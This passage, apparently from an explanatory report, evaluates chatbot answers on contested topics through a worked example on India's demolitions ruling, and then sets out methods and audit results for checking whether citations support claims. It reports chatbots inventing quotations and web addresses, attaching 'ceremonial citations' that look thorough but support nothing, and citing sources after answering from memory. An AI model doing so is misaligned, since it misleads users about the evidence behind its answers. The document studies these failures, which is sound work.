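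The chatbots typically described India's demolitions as a contested law-and-order tactic. They differed in how plainly they named the parties, chief ministers, affected communities or recent cases. Replies about West Papua, a region of Indonesia with a long-running independence movement, often mentioned "long-standing tensions" without conveying how many allegations of abuse the security forces face. Dragomir and colleagues conclude that chatbots tend to reduce such disputes to "tensions", "debates" or "complex legacies". From these words, as from "controversial" in the sample answer, readers learn that people disagree but not what anyone did.

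The researchers think that chatbots do better where there is more well-indexed documentation. The replies on LGBTQ+ rights in Egypt support this, since several described in detail the police raids, online entrapment and forced medical examinations that human rights groups have documented for decades. But France's laws on religious dress are also very well documented, in English as well as French, so a lack of sources can't fully explain the omissions. The questions asked for brief descriptions, and a chatbot that has to summarize a bitter dispute in one neutral paragraph may drop specific facts because they sound less neutral than a word like "tensions".

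The country averages support only cautious comparisons. Each published average is consistent with sixteen whole-number scores, one for each chatbot on each of the country's two topics. If the researchers calculated them this way, Peru trails India on balance by a total of only two points across sixteen ratings. India's 3.50 also combines the demolitions with caste, so it isn't a score for either topic alone. The gap between neutrality and balance is firmer evidence, because the raters' comments describe the same kind of omission in many countries.

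The study also had no separate score for completeness. Replies about Egypt tied for the highest factuality average, even though some left out how the authorities keep challengers off the ballot. A rater can reasonably give high marks to a reply that is accurate but incomplete. The overall score averages the four measures, so a high score for tone can make up for leaving out a relevant law. Anyone repeating the study could list the essential facts and separately score whether each reply includes them.

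Dragomir and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They deliberately chose sensitive topics, another panel might have scored the answers differently, and the free versions they tested in 2025 have since changed. The results don't cover paid versions or longer conversations in which the user asks for details.

### What India's Supreme Court decided

The most important document for the sample answer's list is the Supreme Court of India's *In Re* judgment of November 13, 2024. The two judges ruled that officials may not demolish the property of people accused or convicted of crimes without following the procedure that the law requires. Only courts can decide guilt and impose punishment, so an official who demolishes a house because its owner is suspected or convicted of a crime is acting as a judge.

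The judges also reasoned that the Indian constitution's right to life includes a right to shelter, and that demolishing a house because of one resident's alleged crime would collectively punish the others living there. These are often the suspect's parents, spouse and children, whom nobody has accused of anything.

The court then set rules for all demolitions of unauthorised buildings, with some exceptions:

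1. Officials must give the owner or occupier at least 15 days' notice, or longer if local law requires it. The notice must state which rule the building breaks.
2. They must email the district's chief administrator as soon as they have served the notice, so that nobody can backdate it.
3. They must hold a personal hearing. If they still order demolition, they must explain why a lesser step, such as a penalty or removing part of the building, would not be enough.
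4. They must wait another 15 days after the owner receives the order, then film the demolition.

Officials who break these rules risk prosecution and contempt of court proceedings, and may personally have to pay for rebuilding.

The rules don't apply to unauthorised structures in public places such as roads, footpaths and riverbanks, or to demolitions that a court has ordered. As worded, this exception removes the required procedure but doesn't allow officials to use demolition as a punishment.

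Summaries of the ruling differ on details, so the judgment itself is worth consulting. International IDEA's *Supreme Court declares arbitrary demolitions unconstitutional* (2024), from an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, dates the ruling to November 14, one day late. A chatbot could also confuse it with the Supreme Court's ruling of November 6, which, according to Amnesty International's *India* (2024), concerned a single house in the Maharajganj district of Uttar Pradesh that officials demolished in 2019. An answer that cited only that case would leave out the nationwide rules.

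### What the states argued

Tushar Mehta, the Solicitor General, represented the national government and some of the states. He told the court that officials had demolished most of the houses because the buildings broke municipal or village building laws. In some cases, he said, it might be "sheer coincidence" that the owner was also accused of a crime. He added that the states accepted that officials could demolish such buildings only by following the legal procedure, as Uttar Pradesh had said in a sworn statement. Mehta also argued that eight of the demolitions on the petitioners' list involved structures built illegally in public places.

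The petitioners replied that demolishing the suspect's house so soon after the accusation revealed the officials' real motive. They also doubted that it was the only unlawful building in its neighbourhood.

The Supreme Court of India agreed with Mehta that coincidences could happen, but it created a test for them. If officials suddenly choose one building, leave similar ones nearby alone, and act soon after an occupant becomes involved in a criminal case, a court may presume that they meant to punish that person, though the officials can try to prove otherwise. The date of the accusation and what happened to similar buildings nearby are therefore especially important in any report of a single demolition.

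According to the judgment, the states denied that they were using demolition as a punishment and did not defend using it as one. In court, both sides accepted that officials had to follow the law, but they disagreed about what officials had done. A chatbot leaves this out when it says that "supporters" and "critics" disagree about legality.

### What has happened since the ruling

Owners continued to accuse officials of ignoring the court, and a group of their cases reached the Supreme Court of India as contempt petitions. On July 16, 2026, the court sent them to the relevant states' High Courts, asking for decisions within about four months. According to its orders, published with *Imroz Khan versus Sudhir Kumar & Anr* (2026), the petitioners say officials demolished private property without a fair procedure. The officials say they followed the law and that the buildings stood on public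 land or departed from the approved plans. The court expressed no opinion on who was right and kept its temporary protection for the properties in place while the High Courts decide.

In Imroz Khan's case, the High Court of Madhya Pradesh had dismissed a contempt complaint, partly on the basis that the authorities hadn't known about the 2024 judgment. The Supreme Court of India said this premise was wrong and told the High Court to decide the case again. The High Court had to determine whether the land was public or private, whether the building was authorised, and, if it wasn't, whether officials had followed the required procedure before removing it.

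The first of those questions can matter a great deal because officials who show that a building stood in a public place don't have to meet the 15-day notice rule. *Bulldozer demolitions*, Roy's report for the legal news site Bar and Bench, gives an example from the July hearing. A lawyer for one petitioner said that officials had illegally demolished mosques in Somnath, Gujarat, and that the land was private, with a registered deed and an approved plan. Chief Justice Surya Kant replied that once officials rely on the exception for public land, the dispute becomes one of fact. Another judge, Joymalya Bagchi, said that the 2024 ruling had never given illegal buildings blanket protection.

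The court has kept to this approach. In August 2026 it declined to set a uniform national policy on long-standing unauthorised buildings (Roy, *Supreme Court refuses to issue uniform policy against demolition of long-standing properties*). On November 23 it refused to hear a complaint about the demolition of a 100-year-old mosque in Uttar Pradesh's Saharanpur district and sent the petitioner to the High Court (The New Indian Express, *Saharanpur mosque demolition*, 2026).

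The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling still stands, and the court has only declined to be the first court to examine the facts of each demolition. A chatbot using only the headlines of these reports could easily misreport this as a change in the court's position.

### Counting the people affected

The best count of punitive demolitions, in Amnesty International's *If You Speak Up, Your House Will Be Demolished* (2024), covers only April to June 2022. The report documents at least 128 demolitions, which affected at least 617 people. Of these demolitions, 56 were in Madhya Pradesh, 36 in Gujarat, 25 in Delhi, eight in Assam and three in Uttar Pradesh. The properties included homes, shops and places of worship, and most belonged to Muslims.

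Amnesty investigated 63 of the demolitions in detail. Of the 75 survivors it interviewed, only six had received any notice. One of the others was Hasina Bi, a 56-year-old from Khargone who had lived in her home for 40 years and had rebuilt it with help from a government housing scheme. She had papers proving she owned it. Officials demolished it on April 11, 2022. She told Amnesty that they gave no warning or reason and didn't let her family collect their belongings.

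Amnesty campaigns against these demolitions, and it interviewed people it found in the affected towns about a year afterwards, so six in 75 is not an estimate for all demolitions in India. The figure is still hard to reconcile with the states' position that officials followed the procedure. The states could rebut it by producing dated copies of the notices.

People prosecuted over the violence or protests, or their relatives, owned or rented only 20 of the 63 properties. The usual description, "homes of people accused of crimes", fits fewer than a third of the cases that Amnesty examined most closely. Amnesty regards the others as retaliation against a whole community. The difference also matters legally, because the Supreme Court's presumption of punishment depends on whether an occupant is involved in a criminal case.

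A chatbot can also easily misuse the much larger figures in circulation. Rediff's *Demolitions Double in 7 Years; Rehab Remains Scarce* (2026) reports that 344,768 houses were demolished and about 1.6 million people displaced between 2017 and 2023. The figures come from the Housing and Land Rights Network (HLRN), which records forced evictions of every kind. According to HLRN's *Main Findings on Forced Evictions in India*, 59% of the people evicted in 2022 and 2023 were removed in slum clearance, "beautification" and similar drives, and 35% for roads, railways and other development projects. HLRN mentions evictions that seemed punitive, including those in Khargone and Prayagraj, but doesn't count them separately.

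An answer that attached the 1.6 million to punitive demolitions would overstate the documented number by a factor of more than 2,000. It would also misstate the law, because court orders led to the eviction of 259,845 of the 515,752 people HLRN recorded in 2023, and the 2024 rules don't apply to demolitions ordered by a court. An accurate answer could use Amnesty's figure with its dates, or say there is no reliable national count of punitive demolitions.

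### Scoring the sample answer

The table shows the sample's scores as an answer to the question of whether it is right for Indian authorities to demolish the homes of people accused of crimes.

| Fact | Importance | What the sample has | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that officials may not demolish homes as punishment | Essential | Nothing | 0 |
| Relatives who are not accused of anything lose their homes too | Essential | Only "properties" | 0 |
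| The states deny punishing anyone and say the buildings broke the law | Essential | "Enforce planning law", credited to "supporters", without the denial | ½ |
| Courts are deciding whether particular demolitions broke the ruling | Essential | "Its legality is debated" | 0, misleading |
| Officials may still remove unlawful buildings if they follow the procedure | Helpful | Nothing | 0 |
| The states in which it happened | Helpful | "Several states" | ½ |
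| At least 617 people lost homes, businesses or places of worship in April to June 2022 | Helpful | Nothing | 0 |
| Six of 75 survivors interviewed had received notice | Helpful | Nothing | 0 |

The sample gets half a point out of four for the essential facts. The missing helpful facts shouldn't count against it, since four sentences could hardly hold them all. Another reviewer might classify some facts differently. For example, the number of people affected would be essential if the user had asked how widespread the practice is. But it would be hard to justify classifying the ruling as merely helpful, because the question is whether officials are entitled to do this.

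"Its legality is debated" would have been a fair, if vague, description in early 2024, before the Supreme Court had ruled. The court ruled in November 2024, and the phrase now leaves out both that ruling and the remaining dispute, which is about what officials did at particular addresses. A reader who wrongly thinks the law is unclear will wait for a ruling or a new statute instead of checking the notice, the title deed and the neighbours' buildings.

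If a family asks a chatbot about a threat to demolish their home and it answers that the legality is debated, they may not learn that officials must normally give them 15 days' notice and a hearing.

A better last sentence would be "In 2024 India's Supreme Court barred officials from demolishing homes as punishment, and High Courts are now hearing claims that some broke the ruling." It has 24 words instead of nine, but cutting "According to the BBC and other outlets" from the start of the answer would save seven.

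## Checking whether each citation supports its claim

A link on a sentence about the Supreme Court's ruling is useful only if it leads to a page that reports the ruling. If the page covers the demolitions of 2022 and never mentions the court, the sentence is still true, but readers can't use the link to confirm it. They have to read the page to find that out.

### How to check a link

The check has five steps:

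1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Pair each claim with the links attached to it.
3. Open each page and note who published it and when.
4. Find the passage that bears on the claim, and read the paragraphs around it.
5. Grade the page as supporting the claim, partly supporting it, silent on it or contradicting it.

The table applies the grades to the claim that India's Supreme Court barred officials in 2024 from demolishing homes as punishment.

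| Grade | What the linked page contains |
|---|---|
| Supporting | A report of the November 2024 ruling and what it forbids |
| Partly supporting | A report that the court set a notice period for demolitions, without the ban on using them as punishment |
| Silent | An account of demolitions in 2022 that never mentions the court |
| Contradicting | A statement that the court allowed officials to punish suspects this way |

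The grade depends only on whether the linked page supports the claim. A claim can be true even if the page doesn't support it, and a page that makes the same mistake as the answer will fully support a false claim.

Pairing claims with links is hard because chatbots don't show how much of the text a link covers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a link at the end of a passage to every unlinked sentence before it. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) counts only the links on the sentence itself. The sample's third sentence, "Critics argue that they target Muslims", has no link, but the next sentence has link 1. If link 1 covers both, the sentence about critics passes as long as the page quotes such a critic. Otherwise, it has no source. Counting only a sentence's own links is better for short answers,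 because readers have no reason to guess that a link also covers the sentence before.

Journalists in the 2025 EBU and BBC study reported that a full check of a single answer could take several hours. A reader with ten minutes should start with the numbers, the quotations and any statement about the law.

### What counts as support

Researchers at Google have turned the idea of support into an exact test. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if it meets two conditions:

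- The system supplies one or more passages, P, along with the statement, s.
- An ordinary reader who interprets s as of a particular time, t, would agree that "According to P, s".

The reader doesn't have to be certain, and whoever runs the test chooses how confident is confident enough.

Readers first have to work out what the statement means in context. In one of the paper's examples, a system that has been discussing George Harrison's first solo album adds that "he was 25 years old", meaning when the album came out. A Wikipedia paragraph that gives his birth in February 1943 and the album's release in November 1968 supports this, even though it doesn't include the number 25. A harder example is the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* films last 558 minutes in total. A page that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports this only for a reader who knows that these three films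 make up the trilogy and assumes that all three figures are for the cinema versions.

The time matters because a page can support a claim about the past but not the same claim about today. When the BBC asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. An article from 2022 that quotes lawyers on both sides would support "its legality was debated in 2022", but not the sample's claim, which is in the present tense.

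By the same test, a page supports a claim about somebody's opinion only if it shows that they hold that opinion. The page cited for "Supporters say the demolitions deter crime" must include supporters saying so. A study that found a fall in crime would support a different claim, that the demolitions deter crime.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave out whether the source is true or any good. A reviewer has to judge that separately.

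### Changes of scope, certainty, cause and speaker

Unsupported claims are easiest to miss when the page and the claim share most of their words. The broadcasters' study contains many examples.

A claim changes scope when it covers more or less than the cited page does. Gemini wrote in an answer to the BBC that buying disposable vapes would become illegal, but the new law banned selling and supplying them. ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake when it wrote "25 of 219" weather events instead of 25 of 29.

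An answer can easily misstate how certain a legal source is. If it cited the Indian Supreme Court's 2024 judgment for the claim that "the court found officials had demolished houses as punishment", it would be presenting a presumption, which officials can rebut, as a finding.

When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked Gemini how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Gemini wrote that the tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, fentanyl was the reason for the tariffs, which were a punishment for failing to act against trafficking of the drug. Anyone who checked the citation by searching the page for "fentanyl" would find the word and might not notice the error.

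The order of events can also imply a cause. Peter Sullivan spent more than 38 years in prison in Britain before a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation "following his exoneration", but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began during the appeal. The BBC's reviewer called this materially unfair to the police, presumably because it suggests they waited for the verdict.

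An opinion often reads as fact when a chatbot repeats it without attribution. Copilot's answer to Czech Radio stated that NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra, and adding "Vondra said" would have made the sentence accurate.

Quotations are the quickest to check, since a reader can search the cited page for the exact words. Perplexity quoted the trade union leader Sharon Graham as objecting to "drastic pay reductions", but in the cited BBC article she called them "savage pay cuts". Two other quotations in the same answer appeared to be invented. Of the 1,053 answers in the study that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

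The cited page can also give the opposite impression from the claim. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, the answer included the claim that the European Union had "repeatedly raised concerns" about the rule of law in Hungary, with a link to an SRF article reporting that the EU was reluctant to criticise Hungary. Both could be true, since the EU may have raised concerns several times despite its reluctance, and a fact-checker who never opened the link might well pass the sentence.

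Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for links that make an answer look thoroughly researched but don't support its claims. In one of Yle's tests, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia article about Yle in its answer to a question about the Pope. It had been asked to use Yle's material, and it probably got only as far as finding the name. The answer was also wrong, because it named Pope Francis, who had died the month before.

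### Broken, closed and unsuitable sources

A link that doesn't open can't get any of the four grades, because there is no page to compare with the claim. Reviewers should record it as "could not check" and look for an archived copy. The page may never have existed. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all invented plausible addresses during the broadcasters' study, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed stories on polarising subjects.

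Pages behind a paywall also count as "could not check", although they may be excellent sources. If the page covers a court ruling or official report, the original document is often free.

Some links open a page that keeps changing. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked about bird flu, Copilot's only source was a Bing search for the topic on RTBF's site. The results may differ from day to day, so a reader can't know what Copilot found there. Ukraine's Suspilne complained similarly about links to front pages and topic pages.

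A source can also be unsuitable even if it supports the claim. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports. Perplexity cited a satirical column, without saying it was satire, for its claim that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostility. ChatGPT used a Reddit thread to explain why East Germans vote for the AfD, a right-wing party.

Whether a source is suitable depends on the claim it is cited for. The Kremlin's website is a good source for what the Russian government claims. But when Gemini used Kremlin and embassy pages to answer how long Vladimir Putin had been president, RTBF pointed out that those pages left out the constitutional changes that had let him stay in office. Similarly, an Indian minister's speech is the best source for the minister's claim that demolitions deter crime, but a poor one for whether crime fell.

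### Citation recall and precision

Once a reviewer has graded every pair, two scores can summarise the result. Gao and colleagues defined them for ALCE, a set of test questions for models that cite their sources. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of the answer's citations that help support the statement they are attached to.

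In the formulas, s is a statement, which is one sentence in most of the benchmark. φ(P, s) equals 1 if the passages P fully support s and 0 otherwise. ALCE computes φ using a language model trained to compare two texts.

- **Recall of s** = 1 if s has at least one citation and φ(all its citations together, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Citation recall** = the sum of these values ÷ the number of statements.
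- **A citation c is irrelevant** if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other citations of s, s) = 1.
- **Precision of c** = 1 if the recall of s is 1 and c is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Citation precision** = the sum of these values ÷ the number of citations.

The sample's second sentence, "Supporters say the demolitions deter crime and enforce planning law", illustrates the rule about irrelevance. It has links 2 and 3. Suppose page 2 covers only crime and page 3 only planning law. The pages support the full sentence only when taken together, so recall is 1. Removing either link would leave half the sentence unsupported, so neither is irrelevant and both get a precision of 1.

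Now suppose page 2 covers both points and page 3 covers only planning law. The formula marks link 3 as irrelevant because page 2 supports the whole sentence on its own and page 3 doesn't. But page 3 is on the subject and supports half the sentence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks this kind of partial support.

If both pages fully supported the sentence, both links would get full marks. Gao and colleagues chose not to penalise extra citations, because human writers also cite several sources for important claims. But the score doesn't show whether the two pages carry the same news agency report.

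### Scoring the sample answer

The sample's three pages are made up, and so are the contents described here. Suppose page 1 is a BBC article from 2025. It lists demolitions in several states, mentions the work of other outlets, and reports a Supreme Court ruling that officials may not demolish homes as punishment. Page 2 quotes officials who make both of the supporters' arguments. Page 3 is about a new railway station.

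| Sentence | Links | Result | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorities have demolished properties in several states | 1 | Page 1 supports it | 1 | Link 1: 1 |
| 2. Supporters say the demolitions deter crime and enforce planning law | 2, 3 | Page 2 supports it and page 3 is silent | 1 | Link 2: 1; link 3: 0 |
| 3. Critics argue that they target Muslims | None | No page to check | 0 | None |
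| 4. The practice remains controversial and its legality is debated | 1 | Page 1 contradicts it | 0 | Link 1: 0 |
| Total | | | 2/4 | 2/4 |

Both scores are 0.5. The third and fourth sentences count as equally bad because each has a recall of 0, but their faults are very different. The third lacks a link that would be easy to find, while the fourth contains an error that could have been corrected from the page it cites.

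Deleting the third and fourth sentences and link 3 would improve both scores. The answer would then read: "According to the BBC and other outlets, Indian authorities have demolished properties in several states. Supporters say the demolitions deter crime and enforce planning law." Both remaining sentences have full support and both remaining links provide it, so recall and precision would rise to 1.0. But the answer would give only the supporters' side and nothing about the law.

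A better repair would get the same scores. It would link the critics' claim to Amnesty International's report, replace the last sentence with one about the ruling, and drop link 3. The new last sentence could keep link 1, because page 1 reports the ruling.

Gao and colleagues found a similar loophole in their test. A system that copied the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result would get almost perfect citation scores while leaving out much of the answer, so they also measure whether answers are correct and complete. For a contested question, a reviewer can check both with a list of essential facts, such as the one on which the sample scored half a point out of four.

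### What audits of citations have found

Early audits often tested whether chatbots could find the right page. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by CJR in March 2025, tested eight AI search tools on excerpts from 200 news articles. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave each tool the excerpts and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages.

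Those tools are now out of date, and so is the idea that chatbots mostly invent links. In 2026, Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC checked 2,159 links from GPT-5.4, and only one failed. Comparing this result with the Tow Center's doesn't measure progress exactly, because few people ask a chatbot to trace an excerpt back to its source, as the Tow Center did.

Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models web search and 130 research questions, then used software to pull out each sentence of the resulting reports with its links. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model made the last two judgments, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its fact checks by hand. These are some of the results:

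| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and finds a real page on the right subject still knows very little about whether the page supports the claim. For example, the headline of a cited article about demolitions in India might match the sample's topic, but the article might not support the sentence that cites it.

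The figures in the last column may be somewhat too low. The software applied each link to all the unlinked sentences before it, but some models may use a link to support only the last one. The relevance check also used only the first 5,000 characters of a page. If the fact check used the same extract, it would have failed any claim whose support came further down. These problems are unlikely to explain the gap of almost 40 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, since the same rules applied to both.

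Onweller and colleagues found that citations from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 supported fewer claims when the models searched more. As search tool use rose from 2 to 150 times per question, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. GPT-5.4's score fell unevenly. It was down to 46% at 10 uses, stayed between 35% and 43% from 30 to 100 uses, and then dropped sharply at 150. Because the study tested only two models, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

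In a much larger audit, *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 real questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from medicine and law to programming, to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The 112,000 answers contained about 1.27 million pairs of a sentence and a cited page, of which 761,495 could be evaluated. A language model scored each of these from 1 to 5 on how faithfully the sentence reflected the page, how well that type of source suited the subject, and how well the page's purpose suited the question. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

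By this measure, 30.6% of citations distorted their source and 27.1% came from an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. Only 5.1% came from a page with the wrong purpose, such as a promotional page cited on a factual question. In most of the distortions, the claim did not appear on the page at all. Subtle changes of scope or certainty were much rarer, so a reader can catch most distortions just by checking whether the claim is on the page.

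The models that chose the best sources often didn't represent them most accurately. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources in only 8.0% of citations, but 42.3% of its citations distorted the page. Claude Haiku distorted the page in only 12.3% of citations but used unsuitable sources in 30.1%. A link to an official website is therefore no evidence that the claim comes from that site. Models from the same company had similar results, which suggests that the company's search system matters as well as the model.

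Seo and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they could open only 58.3% of the web addresses, and many of the rest were forums. That is reasonable for the rate of unsuitable sources, since forums are often unsuitable, but not for the rate of distortion, because a model might represent a forum post accurately. Their claim that up to 96% of users encounter a misleading citation also needs caution. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 90%, and the measure counts anyone who gets at least one bad citation, which is more likely when an answer has more citations.

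In medicine, 30% to 50% of statements may lack adequate support from their sources, according to a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues that Suzgun and colleagues cite. Even at the lower figure, if each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, an answer with four statements would be fully supported only 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In practice, unsupported statements probably cluster in the worst answers, which would make the share of fully supported answers higher.

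The results of Suzgun and colleagues' own audit, based on BBC news, look much better. The best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. But scores fell by 16% to 17% on average when the researchers removed the answer options in a one-day test. Each question also asked for only one fact. A research report contains far more claims, so a model that does well on the news questions can still give many bad citations in a report.

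Checking whether a citation supports its claim can miss errors that come from using the wrong source. In the news audit, more than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot retrieved the wrong source or found nothing relevant. When it had the right source, it almost always found the right answer there. If a chatbot takes a figure from the wrong page and links to that page, the citation supports the figure, but the answer is still wrong. Reviewers therefore need to check whether the page answers the user's question as well as whether it contains the claim.

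### Whether the model used the page

A page can support a claim that the model got from somewhere else. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish between a correct citation, which supports its statement, and a faithful one. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) A citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

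- The model retrieved the document.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

Many papers use "faithfulness" for the second condition alone, but here it means all three.

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for the capital of Germany. The model produces the answer, Berlin, from its training and then searches the retrieved pages for something to cite. If it picks a page that names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct but not faithful. If it picks a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is incorrect as well as unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call answering first and finding a source afterwards "post-rationalization".

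Researchers tested whether Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to give answers with sources, was citing documents because their words matched the answer. They took short phrases that the model had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents, and asked the same question again. The added phrase explains nothing, so citing a document for it suggests that the model was matching words. When the phrase appeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random one, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

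The paper's summary overstates this result as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. The 57% is how often the model cited one kind of planted document, which ordinary search results don't contain. The experiment still shows that matching words can be enough to get a document cited, at least by this 2024 model.

Gao and colleagues tested a system that adds all its citations after writing the answer. On one set of Wikipedia questions, ChatGPT answered from memory, and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers were almost as correct as when ChatGPT was given the passages first (38.3 against 40.4 out of 100), but citation recall was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6%.

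A more direct test of faithfulness is to remove a source and see whether the answer changes. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, remove one retrieved document at a time, generate the answer again, and compare the two versions. Their influence score is 0.8 times the change in the answer's words plus 0.2 times the change in its citations. Each document then gets one of four labels:

| | Removing it changes the output | Removing it changes little |
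|---|---|---|
| The answer cites it | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| The answer doesn't cite it | Uncited but influential | Low influence |

In Faizan and Alharthi's worked example, a small model had to answer whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Its citations passed an ordinary check, but one cited document only weakly influenced the answer, and seven uncited documents influenced it more strongly. This result is partly due to the method, which usually sets the threshold at the median score, so about half the documents always count as influential. Faizan and Alharthi also turned off the removal test for their full run of 7,405 questions, because it needs about eleven answers per question, so they have no estimate of how common the problem is.

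Removal tests can also mislead when two pages contain the same fact. Removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, so both appear unused. A tester can avoid this by removing both pages at once. Wallat and colleagues suggest altering the fact in the cited document instead. A model that used the document should then change its statement or switch to another source.

Readers can't run these tests in an ordinary chatbot, and mostly don't need to. If the cited page supports the claim, they can verify it there even if the model got it from somewhere else. Developers have more reason to care where an answer came from, because a model that answers from memory may keep giving an old answer after the facts change.

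That could explain the sample's last sentence. A model trained mostly on articles from before November 2024 might write "its legality is debated" from memory, then cite page 1 because it mentions the law. If a developer removes page 1 and the sentence stays the same, it probably came from memory, unless another retrieved page contains the same claim. If the sentence disappears, the model probably misread page 1.

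## Running the checks on many answers

A full check of one answer can take several hours. At three hours each, 300 answers would take one person more than five months, so anyone comparing chatbots has to automate part of the work.

### What software can do and what needs a specialist

| Task | Who can do it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Open every link and record whether it works | Software | Recording a page that blocks the software as a dead link |
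| Split the answer into claims | A language model | Dropping a qualification, such as "in 2022" |
| Compare each claim with its linked page | A language model, with people checking a sample | Passing a claim because the page uses the same words |
| Find vague attributions | A language model, with people deciding which ones matter | Missing those that contain a name, such as "the BBC and other outlets" |
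| Decide which facts are essential | A specialist | Leaving the list unchanged after a new court ruling |
| Weigh the evidence for each position | A specialist | Counting the pages that repeat a view instead of the evidence for it |

Language models are better at listing an answer's sources than at judging them. Santa Clara University's *Detecting journalistic sourcing at scale* tested 13 models on news stories in which people had marked the sources. All 13 extracted names, titles and types of source with 80% to 93% accuracy. Only two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 80% at finding all the sourced statements in a story, and none scored above 56% at explaining why a story included a source. Newer models probably score higher.

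A specialist doesn't have to read every answer, because one list of essential facts can be used to check every chatbot that gets the same question. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes how the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, did this in June 2026 with six models and 150 questions about voting in ten US states. The researchers first used official sources to write a full answer to each question, including deadlines and exceptions. A language model then compared the chatbots' replies with these answers and pointed out possible faults, and seven analysts made the final decisions. The 150 reference answers were used to check 1,800 replies in English and Spanish.

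For the question about demolitions in India, a lawyer could add the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling to the list once, and a model could then look for it in every chatbot's answer. Without the list, a model that searches the same web pages as the chatbot may also miss the ruling and approve the answer.

### How reliable automated judges are

Most automated support checks rely on entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. *WebCiteS* (2024), a study of summaries of Chinese search results, used software to split each summary sentence into smaller claims and compare them with the sources. The best entailment model's results matched people's citations 82.3% of the time.

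Accuracy alone can make a poor judge look good. If 90% of claims have support, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate but misses every unsupported claim. Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging the F1 scores for "supported" and "unsupported", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. Each F1 score combines precision and recall for one label. The judge that passes everything would get a macro-F1 of about 47%. On *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a collection of statements that people had compared with their cited evidence, a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached a macro-F1 of only about 80%.

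Models have improved greatly since then, but a judge that works on one kind of answer can still fail on another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight automatic scorers on the four datasets in AttributionBench. They measured AUROC, the chance that a scorer rates a random supported statement above a random unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One entailment model scored 0.90 on short factual claims but 0.53 on long answers. BERTScore, which measures how similar the wording of two texts is, did better on the long answers (0.91) than on the short claims (0.69).

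Long evidence may be the cause, since the evidence averaged 321 words for the long answers and 103 for the short claims. On a separate set of long answers with short evidence, the same entailment model did best of all, at 0.80. Ding and colleagues don't claim to have proved this explanation, and they advise testing any scorer on the kind of answers it will grade. Choosing the scorer with the best average on the other datasets gave an AUROC 0.17 lower than the best choice did.

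Claude Opus 4.8 also served as a judge. It scored between 0.73 and 0.92 and always stayed above chance, but it cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers and gave no usable score for 72 of 480 items. If those 72 were the hardest, its results overstate its performance.

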